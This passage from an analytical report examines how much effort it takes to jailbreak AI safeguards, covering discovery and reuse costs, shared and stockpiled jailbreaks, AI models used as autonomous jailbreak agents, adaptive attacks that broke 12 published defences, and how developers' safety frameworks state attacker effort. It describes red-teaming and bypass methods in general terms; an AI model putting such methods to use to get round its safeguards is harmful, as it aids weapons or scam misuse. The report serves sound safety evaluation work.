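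Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model. A sensible attacker would skip any answer that took more time to extract than it saved, and so would do better than the formula predicts. The assumption can therefore understate the risk. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Use by developers and governments

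Anthropic has published a detailed argument of this kind for real models, but it relies more on qualitative judgement than on a formula. In May 2025 the company said it expected people seeking weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it aimed to put "significant obstacles" in their way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) took the same view and rated the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

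The company used the share of days on which a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available, rather than an evasion-cost curve. It had predicted that this would happen on one day in every five to ten, or fewer. By February it knew of no such day in more than six months, although fixing the jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped.

The prediction is less reassuring than it sounds, because one day in ten would come to about 18 days over a six-month project, and a patient attacker could save her questions for those days. The observed record is better evidence, but it covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic also searched private forums and found nothing, but it acknowledges it can't tell whether there was nothing to find or it couldn't get into the right places.

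Anthropic's August 2026 report gave some probabilities for a different threat, new kinds of weapon made by well-resourced groups. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), lists them: a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries, a 1% to 10% chance that it succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall range was ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. The calculation has no term for the hours a jailbreak takes, so it can't show how much risk stronger safeguards would remove.

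A risk estimate also needs a limit to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. The company's framework named a severity, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but described the acceptable likelihood only with words such as "non-trivial".

Governments have mostly contributed advice and methods, including AISI's work on the example safety case. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the American and British testers advised the company on what evidence its threat models needed.

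### Do ten hours deter anyone?

Some critics estimate that about 10 hours of work will jailbreak almost any model. They argue that this is a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon, because the rest of the project takes far longer. In the worked example, a single 10-hour delay prevented less than 3% of the added deaths, which supports their argument.

Defenders of safeguards reply that many would-be attackers are unskilled or impulsive. Impulsiveness reduces the risk less than it seems to, because someone too impulsive to spend ten hours on a jailbreak wouldn't spend six months in a laboratory either. Lack of skill matters more. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people in the world have a science or engineering bachelor's degree and enough money to try, compared with about 150,000 who have doctorates in laboratory biology. Few people in either group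 know how to attack an AI model, and a jailbreak that takes an expert ten hours could take them hundreds. Righetti also notes that no direct data exist on how long such people would keep trying.

An unskilled attacker could try to buy a jailbreak. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and the novice in the safety case has only $30,000, so a seller with one such buyer would do better to sell to Anthropic. A seller who found several discreet buyers might earn more from them, though each extra buyer makes Anthropic more likely to learn of the jailbreak.

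The risk of detection is a better reply, and a count of hours mostly leaves it out. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed prompts, and using it for a long project takes many more. If each of 30 requests had a 5% chance of leading to a police report, the attacker would have a 79% chance of at least one. But detection helps only if somebody acts on the warnings. Anthropic said in February that it had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic's later warning that sophisticated attackers know AI companies are looking for them.

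Safeguards have also improved since the ten-hour estimate fairly described most models. The bounty on the final filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, produced no universal jailbreak. One outside team did find a general method that worked on Anthropic's biology filters, which took about 40 person-hours, and the company fixed the vulnerability. But the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that people were still finding narrower jailbreaks and that AISI's automated attack soon followed.

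The narrower jailbreaks matter more if an attacker needs only a few answers. Anthropic assumes an attacker needs dozens, but says it isn't confident that a single session couldn't help. thezvi thinks it could, because someone may be stuck on only one or two problems. For that person, a jailbreak that works on one question is enough, so the delay is 10 hours instead of 300.

Even a long delay may not provide many years of protection. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models people who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. As that cost falls, more people decide the capability is worth it, so measures that raise the cost protect only for a limited time.

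## Why the effort needed changes after release

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard starts to change as soon as the public can use the model. Attackers share what they find and get better tools, while developers ban accounts, fix jailbreaks and retrain their models. An estimate of that effort from pre-release testing can therefore be far too high or too low a few months later.

### Discovery cost and use cost

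Discovery cost is the effort of finding a working jailbreak the first time. Use cost is the effort of using it again once somebody knows it. If discovery takes *D* hours, each use takes *U* hours, and *N* people use the jailbreak once each, the average effort per attacker is

D/N + U.

Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find a jailbreak, and anyone who has it can use it in six minutes.

| People who use the jailbreak | Average effort per attacker |
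|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 hours |
| 10 | 10.1 hours |
| 100 | 1.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |

Even these averages overstate the effort for everyone except the person who found the jailbreak, because the others each spend only six minutes. Sharing a jailbreak can cancel most of a safeguard's benefit. In the earlier example with ten would-be attackers a year, safeguards that took 300 hours to defeat cut expected deaths from 230 to 110. If someone published a jailbreak that kept working, expected deaths would return to about 230.

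A group also finds its first jailbreak sooner than any one member would. If the chance of success per hour is constant and a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours on average, 50 equally skilled hobbyists who each try for an hour a day will find one after two days on average, though few of them would have spent 100 hours on it alone.

A published figure should specify whether it measures the effort needed to discover a jailbreak or the effort needed to use one. AISI's 40-fold comparison, for example, mixed the two. Discovery effort matters most for a capable group working in secret. For people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, the important figures are the effort needed to use a jailbreak and how long a public one keeps working.

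Using a jailbreak can take considerable effort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. The increase is exponential only if a single failure ruins the whole attempt. If the attacker can retry a blocked exchange, the total effort is the sum of the effort for each one, so 200 exchanges at five minutes each take about 17 hours. But every user has to repeat that work for every attack, whereas a universal jailbreak removes most of it.

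### Sharing, practice and looser settings

Jailbreakers share many of their techniques. Timm and colleagues drew most of their 67 techniques from research papers, public code, social media, forums and chat servers. They rarely copied a prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely. Instead they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. A published jailbreak can therefore reduce the effort a skilled person needs to find a working one, even after the original has stopped working.

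Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also repeat Anthropic's warning that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on a black market if no legitimate buyer pays well, but they don't describe an actual sale.

Shared jailbreaks aren't always real. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Someone looking for a working jailbreak online has to sort through claims like this, which adds to the effort needed to use one.

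Practice also makes attackers faster. OpenAI notes that its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, which may partly explain AISI's results on two successive models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says this took them six hours. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards for GPT-5.6, but AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

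Developers sometimes reduce the effort an attack takes by relaxing their own safeguards. OpenAI made its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately strict at launch, blocking roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and said it would reduce the inconvenience to harmless users over time. Anthropic has similar plans for the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June. If a developer relaxes a filter after launch, the attacker effort measured at launch applies only to the safeguard at its strictest.

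### AI models that search for jailbreaks

AI models can now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes an experiment from *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025). Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to jailbreak other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. Success may have varied widely between targets, but the result suggests that a person with little skill could use a model to find jailbreaks.

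How well this works depends on the attacking model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This would favour the developers of the best models against attackers who have to rely on weaker ones. But the survey also describes small models trained specifically to attack that jailbroke much larger ones. Panfilov and colleagues used attacks that imitate human red-teamers, so their trend may not hold for specialised attackers.

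AI models can also improve the attack programs themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that autonomous AI agents with access to the target's weights devised attack methods that beat more than 30 existing ones. The paper argues that such a search should be the minimum test for any new defence. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique from February 2026, also works against hosted models.

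Developers run the same kind of search to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at $1 an hour. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak barely lowered the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's repairs.

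AISI's experts found working jailbreaks for the same model within hours, so we can't conclude that an attacker needs more than $700,000. Even allowing for their special access, a few skilled people can clearly find jailbreaks that others miss despite a large computing budget.

Computing time is also hard to compare between launches. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing, counting only the target model's computation. OpenAI's attacking models had become more efficient by then, so they searched more effectively per GPU-hour. Attackers benefit in the same way whenever a better search program becomes public.

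### Bans, repairs and retraining

Monitoring and bans increase the effort needed both to find a jailbreak and to use one. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious set of limits, which it applies to accounts that its systems rate as higher risk. An attacker's failed attempts can therefore make her later attempts harder, unless she moves to a new account.

A repair mostly affects people who depend on a known jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs a model's help throughout a 180-day project and a new jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. The table shows her total search time if the developer blocks each jailbreak a fixed number of days after she starts using it. The last column assumes she can get around each repair with a variant that takes five hours to develop.

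| Days each jailbreak lasts | Jailbreaks needed | Total if each takes 100 hours | Total if each variant takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26 | 2,600 hours | 225 hours |
| 30 | 6 | 600 hours | 125 hours |
| 90 | 2 | 200 hours | 105 hours |
| 180 | 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours |

Fast repairs are very valuable if they force attackers to search for a new jailbreak from scratch, but much less so if attackers only need to make a small change to the old one. They also don't help against a jailbreak that the developer never notices, or against someone who can ask all her questions in one afternoon.

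Few figures exist for how long repairs take, but two cases give rough upper limits. Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique within three weeks of Fable 5's release. Four private firms began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before the launch on 9 July, so no repair took longer than 36 days. Anthropic has since promised to start work on preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

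A developer may need very few examples of a jailbreak to block it. *Rapid Response* (2024) compared several ways of blocking a jailbreak after seeing it in use. Two of them cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold after a single example of each kind of attack. One matched patterns in the text, and the other retrained a separate filter model. Both worked well on further examples of the same attack, but pattern matching lost much more of its effect on altered versions. Pattern matching depends on how a prompt is written, which an attacker can change while keeping the idea that makes the attack work.

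Blocking prompts one at a time doesn't work because there are too many possible variants. If FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 was representative, about 6 million of the 100 million or more possible combinations would work, and blocking the 63 it found would leave an attacker's chances almost unchanged. *Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares the process to whack-a-mole, because developers train against known attacks and can't list every possible attack in advance. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed.

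Retraining a whole model seems to do more, greatly reducing the value of old jailbreaks. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of established attacks on Astra, none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Searches for new techniques still found some that worked. OpenAI then addressed those, but an attacker could search again.

### Models with released weights

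These repairs can't be applied to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The effort needed to defeat a hosted model's safeguards can rise or fall over time, but for a fixed copy of an open-weight model it can only stay the same or fall, as people publish better ways to remove its protections. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that remain after release. In October 2026, AISI found that such filtering was effective for open-weight protein models but might not withstand further training.

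Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards matter. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare before attackers can easily use a dangerous capability.

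### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may decide not to use it yet, because using it might reveal it to the developer and a later AI model might be worth much more to break. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, describes this choice with a simple model.

It has two main variables. The jailbreak's half-life, *h*, is the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. The capability doubling time, τ, is how long AI models take to double in capability. If the attacker waits Δ months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−Δ/h). The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit per doubling time, so it is 1 at the start, 2 after one doubling time and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting is therefore

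U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ,

or zero if the result is negative. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, from the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. With that figure, waiting pays if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
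|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row uses about five years, the median survival time the post cites for secret flaws in ordinary software. Waiting nearly seven years for a better AI model seems unrealistic. The results also depend heavily on how the value grows. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker should wait as long as possible when *h* is longer than τ and use the jailbreak immediately when *h* is shorter. The post acknowledges that the value could also level off.

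The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. An attacker who can use a jailbreak quietly has less reason to wait, because she can benefit from it now and probably still have it later. The model also doesn't fit attackers who have an urgent purpose or who prefer a guaranteed gain to a 47% chance of a larger one.

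Nobody knows the half-life of a secret jailbreak, but OpenAI's figures give a rough idea for known ones. On its cyber jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, which came out eight weeks later. At most about a fifth of the attacks that worked on Sol can still have worked on Astra. If the decline had been steady, the half-life would be 25 days or less, and attackers would do best to use such jailbreaks at once. But OpenAI could train against attacks it knew about. A jailbreak that its owner has never used is missing from both the training and the test, and may last much longer.

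If the strongest attackers are waiting, estimates based on observed attacks make safeguards look stronger than they are. This error affects counts of public jailbreaks and unclaimed bounties most. It affects timed tests less, because testers have no reason to hold back their best methods. Faster AI progress makes the error worse because it gives attackers reason to wait longer. A jailbreak with a six-month half-life is worth saving for more than four months at the current pace, but for only about three weeks at a slower pace with a doubling time of eight months.

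Some capable people may not be looking for jailbreaks yet. The author expects skilled hackers to start once models become useful enough to them, which would bring stronger attacks even if nobody has been stockpiling jailbreaks.

### When to measure again

A measurement of attacker effort can go out of date very quickly. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but found at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. The random search found more overall in Grok 4.5.

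The safety margin also affects how long a result stays useful. Suppose that better tools and shared knowledge halve the effort needed every *H* months. If a developer's safety argument requires at least *R* hours and the last test gave *E* hours, the result expires after

H × log₂(E/R) months.

If the effort needed to break a safeguard halves every six months (*H* = 6 months) and the requirement is 50 hours, a safeguard that takes 200 hours to break at release will meet the requirement for a year, while one that takes 60 hours will meet it for about seven weeks. Repeatedly timing attacks on one old, unchanged system would give an estimate of *H*.

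Some events should prompt a new test whatever the date:

| Event | Why the old figure may be wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or retrained safeguard | The figure describes a different system | Old jailbreaks first, then a new timed attack |
| Repair of a reported jailbreak | Variants may still work | Variants of that attack on the live system |
| Looser filter settings | The launch version was stricter | A new timed attack |
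| A jailbreak becomes public | Copying it takes no discovery effort | Use cost, and how long the jailbreak lasts |
| A better automated attack becomes public | Discovery takes less work or skill | A timed attack by someone who has the new program |
| A much more capable model comes out | Attackers may use jailbreaks they have saved | Recent traffic, and a new timed attack |
| An open-weight model catches up | Attackers have an easier route | The attack tree, with the new route added |

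Checking the live system matters because a repair can fail for ordinary reasons. After OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the repair worked.

Developers can automate some of this work. OpenAI runs automated attacks continuously while a model is in use, and rerunning old jailbreaks after every change takes little human effort. Timed attacks by experts are too expensive to repeat every week, so it makes sense to save them for the events in the table. Developers should also run one a few weeks after release, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers reported their narrower bypass within three days of the public release.

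## What a claim about attacker effort can establish

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. If a tester gets past a filter in seven hours, seven hours is enough for someone with her skill, access and tools. Another tester might have needed 20 minutes, so the minimum could be far lower.

A failed attack doesn't set a lower limit in the same way, because the result is right-censored and reflects only the methods the tester tried. If she gives up after 100 hours, someone with a better idea might succeed in one hour.

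Failures are more informative when many people fail independently. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of professional testers with ordinary user access will get past a filter within 40 hours, a developer needs at least 59 randomly chosen testers to try for 40 hours each and all fail. If the true share were 5%, the chance of that happening would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The test would take 2,360 hours of work, which costs $472,000 at $200 an hour. If one tester succeeds, the developer needs 93 testers in total, and the other 92 must fail.

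Even then, the result applies only to people like the testers, not to a more skilled attacker or to anyone who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can observe that a system is secure, because being secure includes not being broken in the future. A system without known flaws may be secure, or it may have flaws that nobody has found yet. A claim that a system is insecure therefore cannot be refuted unless it comes with a deadline.

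The same goes for a claim that some measure is necessary for security. To refute it, someone would have to point to a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure. But a single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient.

Herley's main worry is that security measures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one. Users hear, for example, that every account needs its own strong password. Someone who followed this advice for 100 accounts, with 40 bits of randomness in each password, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, including which password belongs to which account. That is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice.

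A similar case for AI is the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers that The Next Web reported. No known attack followed, but this doesn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary, because such attacks are so rare that eleven months without one were likely either way. Still, anyone who thinks classifiers are necessary should be able to name evidence that would change their mind.

One objection is that Herley treats security as all or nothing. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) wrote that security is a spectrum, and that one has to ask whether a system is insecure against a neighbour or against the NSA. Herley's paper partly answers this by showing that claims that a measure *improves* security have the same problem. If people with and without the measure fare equally well, its supporters can say that the main defence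 never failed, or that attackers found an easier route.

Herley's remedy is to state specific conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. Nobody can show that a test has met a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a supporter of the measure can always imagine a more motivated one. The reader's question about neighbours and the NSA is therefore a step towards his solution. A claim that a safeguard will withstand a particular kind of attacker for a set number of hours is a claim of sufficiency, and a test can refute it.

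Herley also raises a problem that applies to effort measures. If we define a password's security as the number of guesses it withstands, a longer password is more secure by definition. But we can't infer from this how many accounts criminals will break into, since they may steal passwords instead of guessing them. Similarly, a filter that takes 300 hours to jailbreak may prevent no harm if attackers can use another model. A test can establish the 300 hours, but a claim about harm also needs evidence about what attackers will do.

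*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic about learning from failure. It suggests that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos proposed for scientific theories and mathematical theorems respectively. On this view, a developer who learns of a jailbreak should revise the claim as well as fix the filter. If attackers break a safeguard in three hours when it was supposed to last 40, repairing it doesn't restore the evidence for the 40-hour claim.

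Whether this makes security research a science is a separate question. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity among researchers about what "scientific" would mean in their field.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

A claim of sufficiency may survive only because nobody has tested it properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material a model reads, such as a web page, to turn the model against its user. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the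 defences.

The difference came from adaptation. The original tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and kept improving it in response to the results. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. In an online competition, over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

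The original near-zero figures may have been accurate for people who copy old attacks, since that is what a fixed list tests. The mistake was to treat them as a result about attackers in general. Adaptive testing also takes a lot of computation. One widely used attack program sends 256,000 queries to the target model to produce a single short piece of text.

Nasr and colleagues didn't measure effort, though. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. That standard suits their question, but a developer worried about novices might still value such a defence. A thousand GPUs for a day would cost $72,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, more than twice the $30,000 budget of the novice in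 Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The defence could stop that novice until someone shared a working attack.

Readers also can't use the success rates to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers mostly kept the test from each defence's original paper. They attacked the defences one at a time, while commercial developers usually combine several.

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed existing automated attacks, but by October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated red team that did better than people. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounties for its biology classifiers that ran from April to September. Across 24 comparisons (eight questions for each of three generations of classifier), the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties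 had run for weeks to months.

Estimating the classifiers' strength from those bounties would have overstated it for an attacker with a similar system. It is unclear how many attackers could build one, because Anthropic hasn't published how much computing power or work the original system required.

### The parts of a usable claim

Suppose a developer announces that "extensive expert testing shows our biology safeguards are robust". No test result could contradict this claim, because the developer could always reply that the attack was unusual or that the safeguards were still fairly robust. The table restates the claim with invented figures so that a test could refute it.

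| Part | Rewritten claim | What a reader couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Break | One method that gets answers to at least 8 of 10 set questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Whether one vague answer counts |
| Attacker | Professional jailbreakers working alone, without biology training | Whether the result applies to novices or teams |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, every model setting, bans switched on | Whether the testers had special help |
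| Methods | Any legal method, including automated attacks adapted to this model, with $2,000 of computing each | Whether the testers only tried old prompts |
| Effort | 20 testers, up to 40 hours each, including preparation | How hard anyone tried |
| Result | One success, after 31 hours; with 95% confidence, at most 22% of such people would succeed within 40 hours | How much could be luck |
| Date and expiry | Tested in October 2026; expires at the end of January 2027, or earlier if the model or filters change or a working jailbreak becomes public | Whether the result still holds |

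If five of ten new testers of the same kind succeeded within 40 hours, the claim would be hard to defend, because a true success rate of 22% would produce five or more successes less than 5% of the time.

Only 5% of the testers succeeded, but with so few of them the true share could be four times as high. A developer whose safety argument requires a limit of 5% therefore hasn't shown that it meets that limit. Patching the one successful jailbreak wouldn't show this either, because the test results would then apply to a filter that is no longer in use.

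Model settings belong under access because they can change the result of a test. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level because, they note, models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They call this choice conservative, and it is if the aim is to show that a model is weak. Testers trying to show that a model is strong should use the available setting that is easiest to attack, as an attacker would. The first round of tests on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning, and no jailbreak got far enough to be retested at the high level.

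### Attackers and effort in current commitments

Most of the main AI safety frameworks identify some kind of attacker, but none of those below states how many hours or dollars jailbreaking a model should take.

| Document | Attackers considered | Effort needed to get past misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Individuals and small teams; for more capable models, well-resourced teams and leading states | Described in words |
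| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Novices with basic technical training; experts at a higher threshold | No figure |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 version | Actors with low to medium resources, for help with weapons | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Chosen by the developer, for theft of the model | No figure |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, July 2026 | None | A defined family of attacks |

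Anthropic describes the attackers it has in mind in the most detail. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could help create new kinds of weapon, even attackers such as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a safeguard that lasts 100 hours is "difficult" to get past.

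These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. When it introduced this version of the policy, Anthropic said that one company acting alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by states.

Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It could test this if it kept the old classifiers and timed how long comparable people took to break the old and new versions. But the standard may not be demanding, because bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in a version that resembled the 2025 design, and attackers have better tools now. Anthropic also says in its roadmap that it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. No developer could guarantee that, but it's still possible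 to publish a dated result for current attackers.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale includes effort, but it rates jailbreaks that people have already found and doesn't set a minimum that a safeguard has to reach.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to measuring effort, since one possible kind of evidence it lists is red teaming that relates attackers' success to the resources they used. It doesn't specify how many resources an attack should take. The EU Code, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaking and leaves the developer to justify how robust that is.

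The figures for attacker effort that do appear concern theft of a model's weights. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, and Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for its more dangerous thresholds, which means withstanding an attack by about 100 people with a year and $10 million. Developers could describe jailbreak attackers in the same way. Showing that a safeguard withstands those attackers would be harder than describing them, but this is equally true of theft.

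FAR.AI defined its standard by attacks instead of attackers. A model should resist a set of common jailbreak techniques and the many ways of combining them. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails is certain to have safeguards below the state of the art, but one that passes may still be insecure. A failure comes with working jailbreaks as evidence, so Herley's complaint about claims of insecurity that nobody can check doesn't apply.

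A pass shows much less, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model, which Nasr and colleagues consider essential. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every candidate, although AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in their own tests. FAR.AI presents the standard only as a minimum, and it works well as one.

### Where failure rates are still the better measure

Many people who get a harmful answer weren't trying to get past a safeguard. Someone might ask which cleaning products work well together and receive a recipe for toxic gas. If 200,000 people a month ask such questions and the model gives a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, about 200 people a month receive one. That number doesn't depend on how many hours an expert needs to jailbreak the model.

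Failure rates, with a simple adjustment for retries, also suit minor misuse on a large scale, where no single success matters much. Suppose a filter misses 4% of two million monthly requests for scam messages, so that 80,000 get through. If everyone whose request failed tried again, up to five attempts in all, with the same 4% chance each time, about 370,000 requests would eventually succeed. The most useful figure is therefore the share of people who eventually get an answer in real use, which developers can estimate from their logs.

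Outages are the closest match to the stuck relief valve. A configuration mistake may stop a classifier from running whether or not anyone is attacking. Suppose this happens once in ten years on average, and the developer checks once a year by sending prompts that the classifier should block. A fault then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the classifier is off about 5% of the time. With a daily check, it is off about 0.01% of the time. The eleven-month gap at Anthropic was a failure of this kind.

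The two measures fit together in the effort-to-breach distribution, F(e), which gives the chance of a breach after effort *e*. The failure rate for a single request is simply F(e) at the smallest possible effort. If *q* is the chance that the classifier is off when someone uses the model, and a person always gets an answer when it is off, the overall chance is

q + (1 − q) × F(e).

The table applies this to the invented examples above, assuming that each person's attempts fall entirely within or entirely outside an outage.

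| Person | Effort | F(e), classifier on | Overall, yearly check | Overall, daily check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | One request | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.11% |
| Casual scammer | One request | 4% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Professional jailbreaker | 40 hours | 22% | 26% | 22% |

The daily check cuts the ordinary user's risk by a factor of more than 40 but barely affects the professional's chances. A stronger filter could greatly reduce the professional's chances but do little about the ordinary user's risk if outages went unnoticed for months. A developer who publishes only one of these rows leaves out a group that the safeguard is supposed to cover.

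The professional's 22% upper limit is also for one person. If ten such people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed within 40 hours would be 92% at that limit and 40% at the 5% rate the testers achieved.
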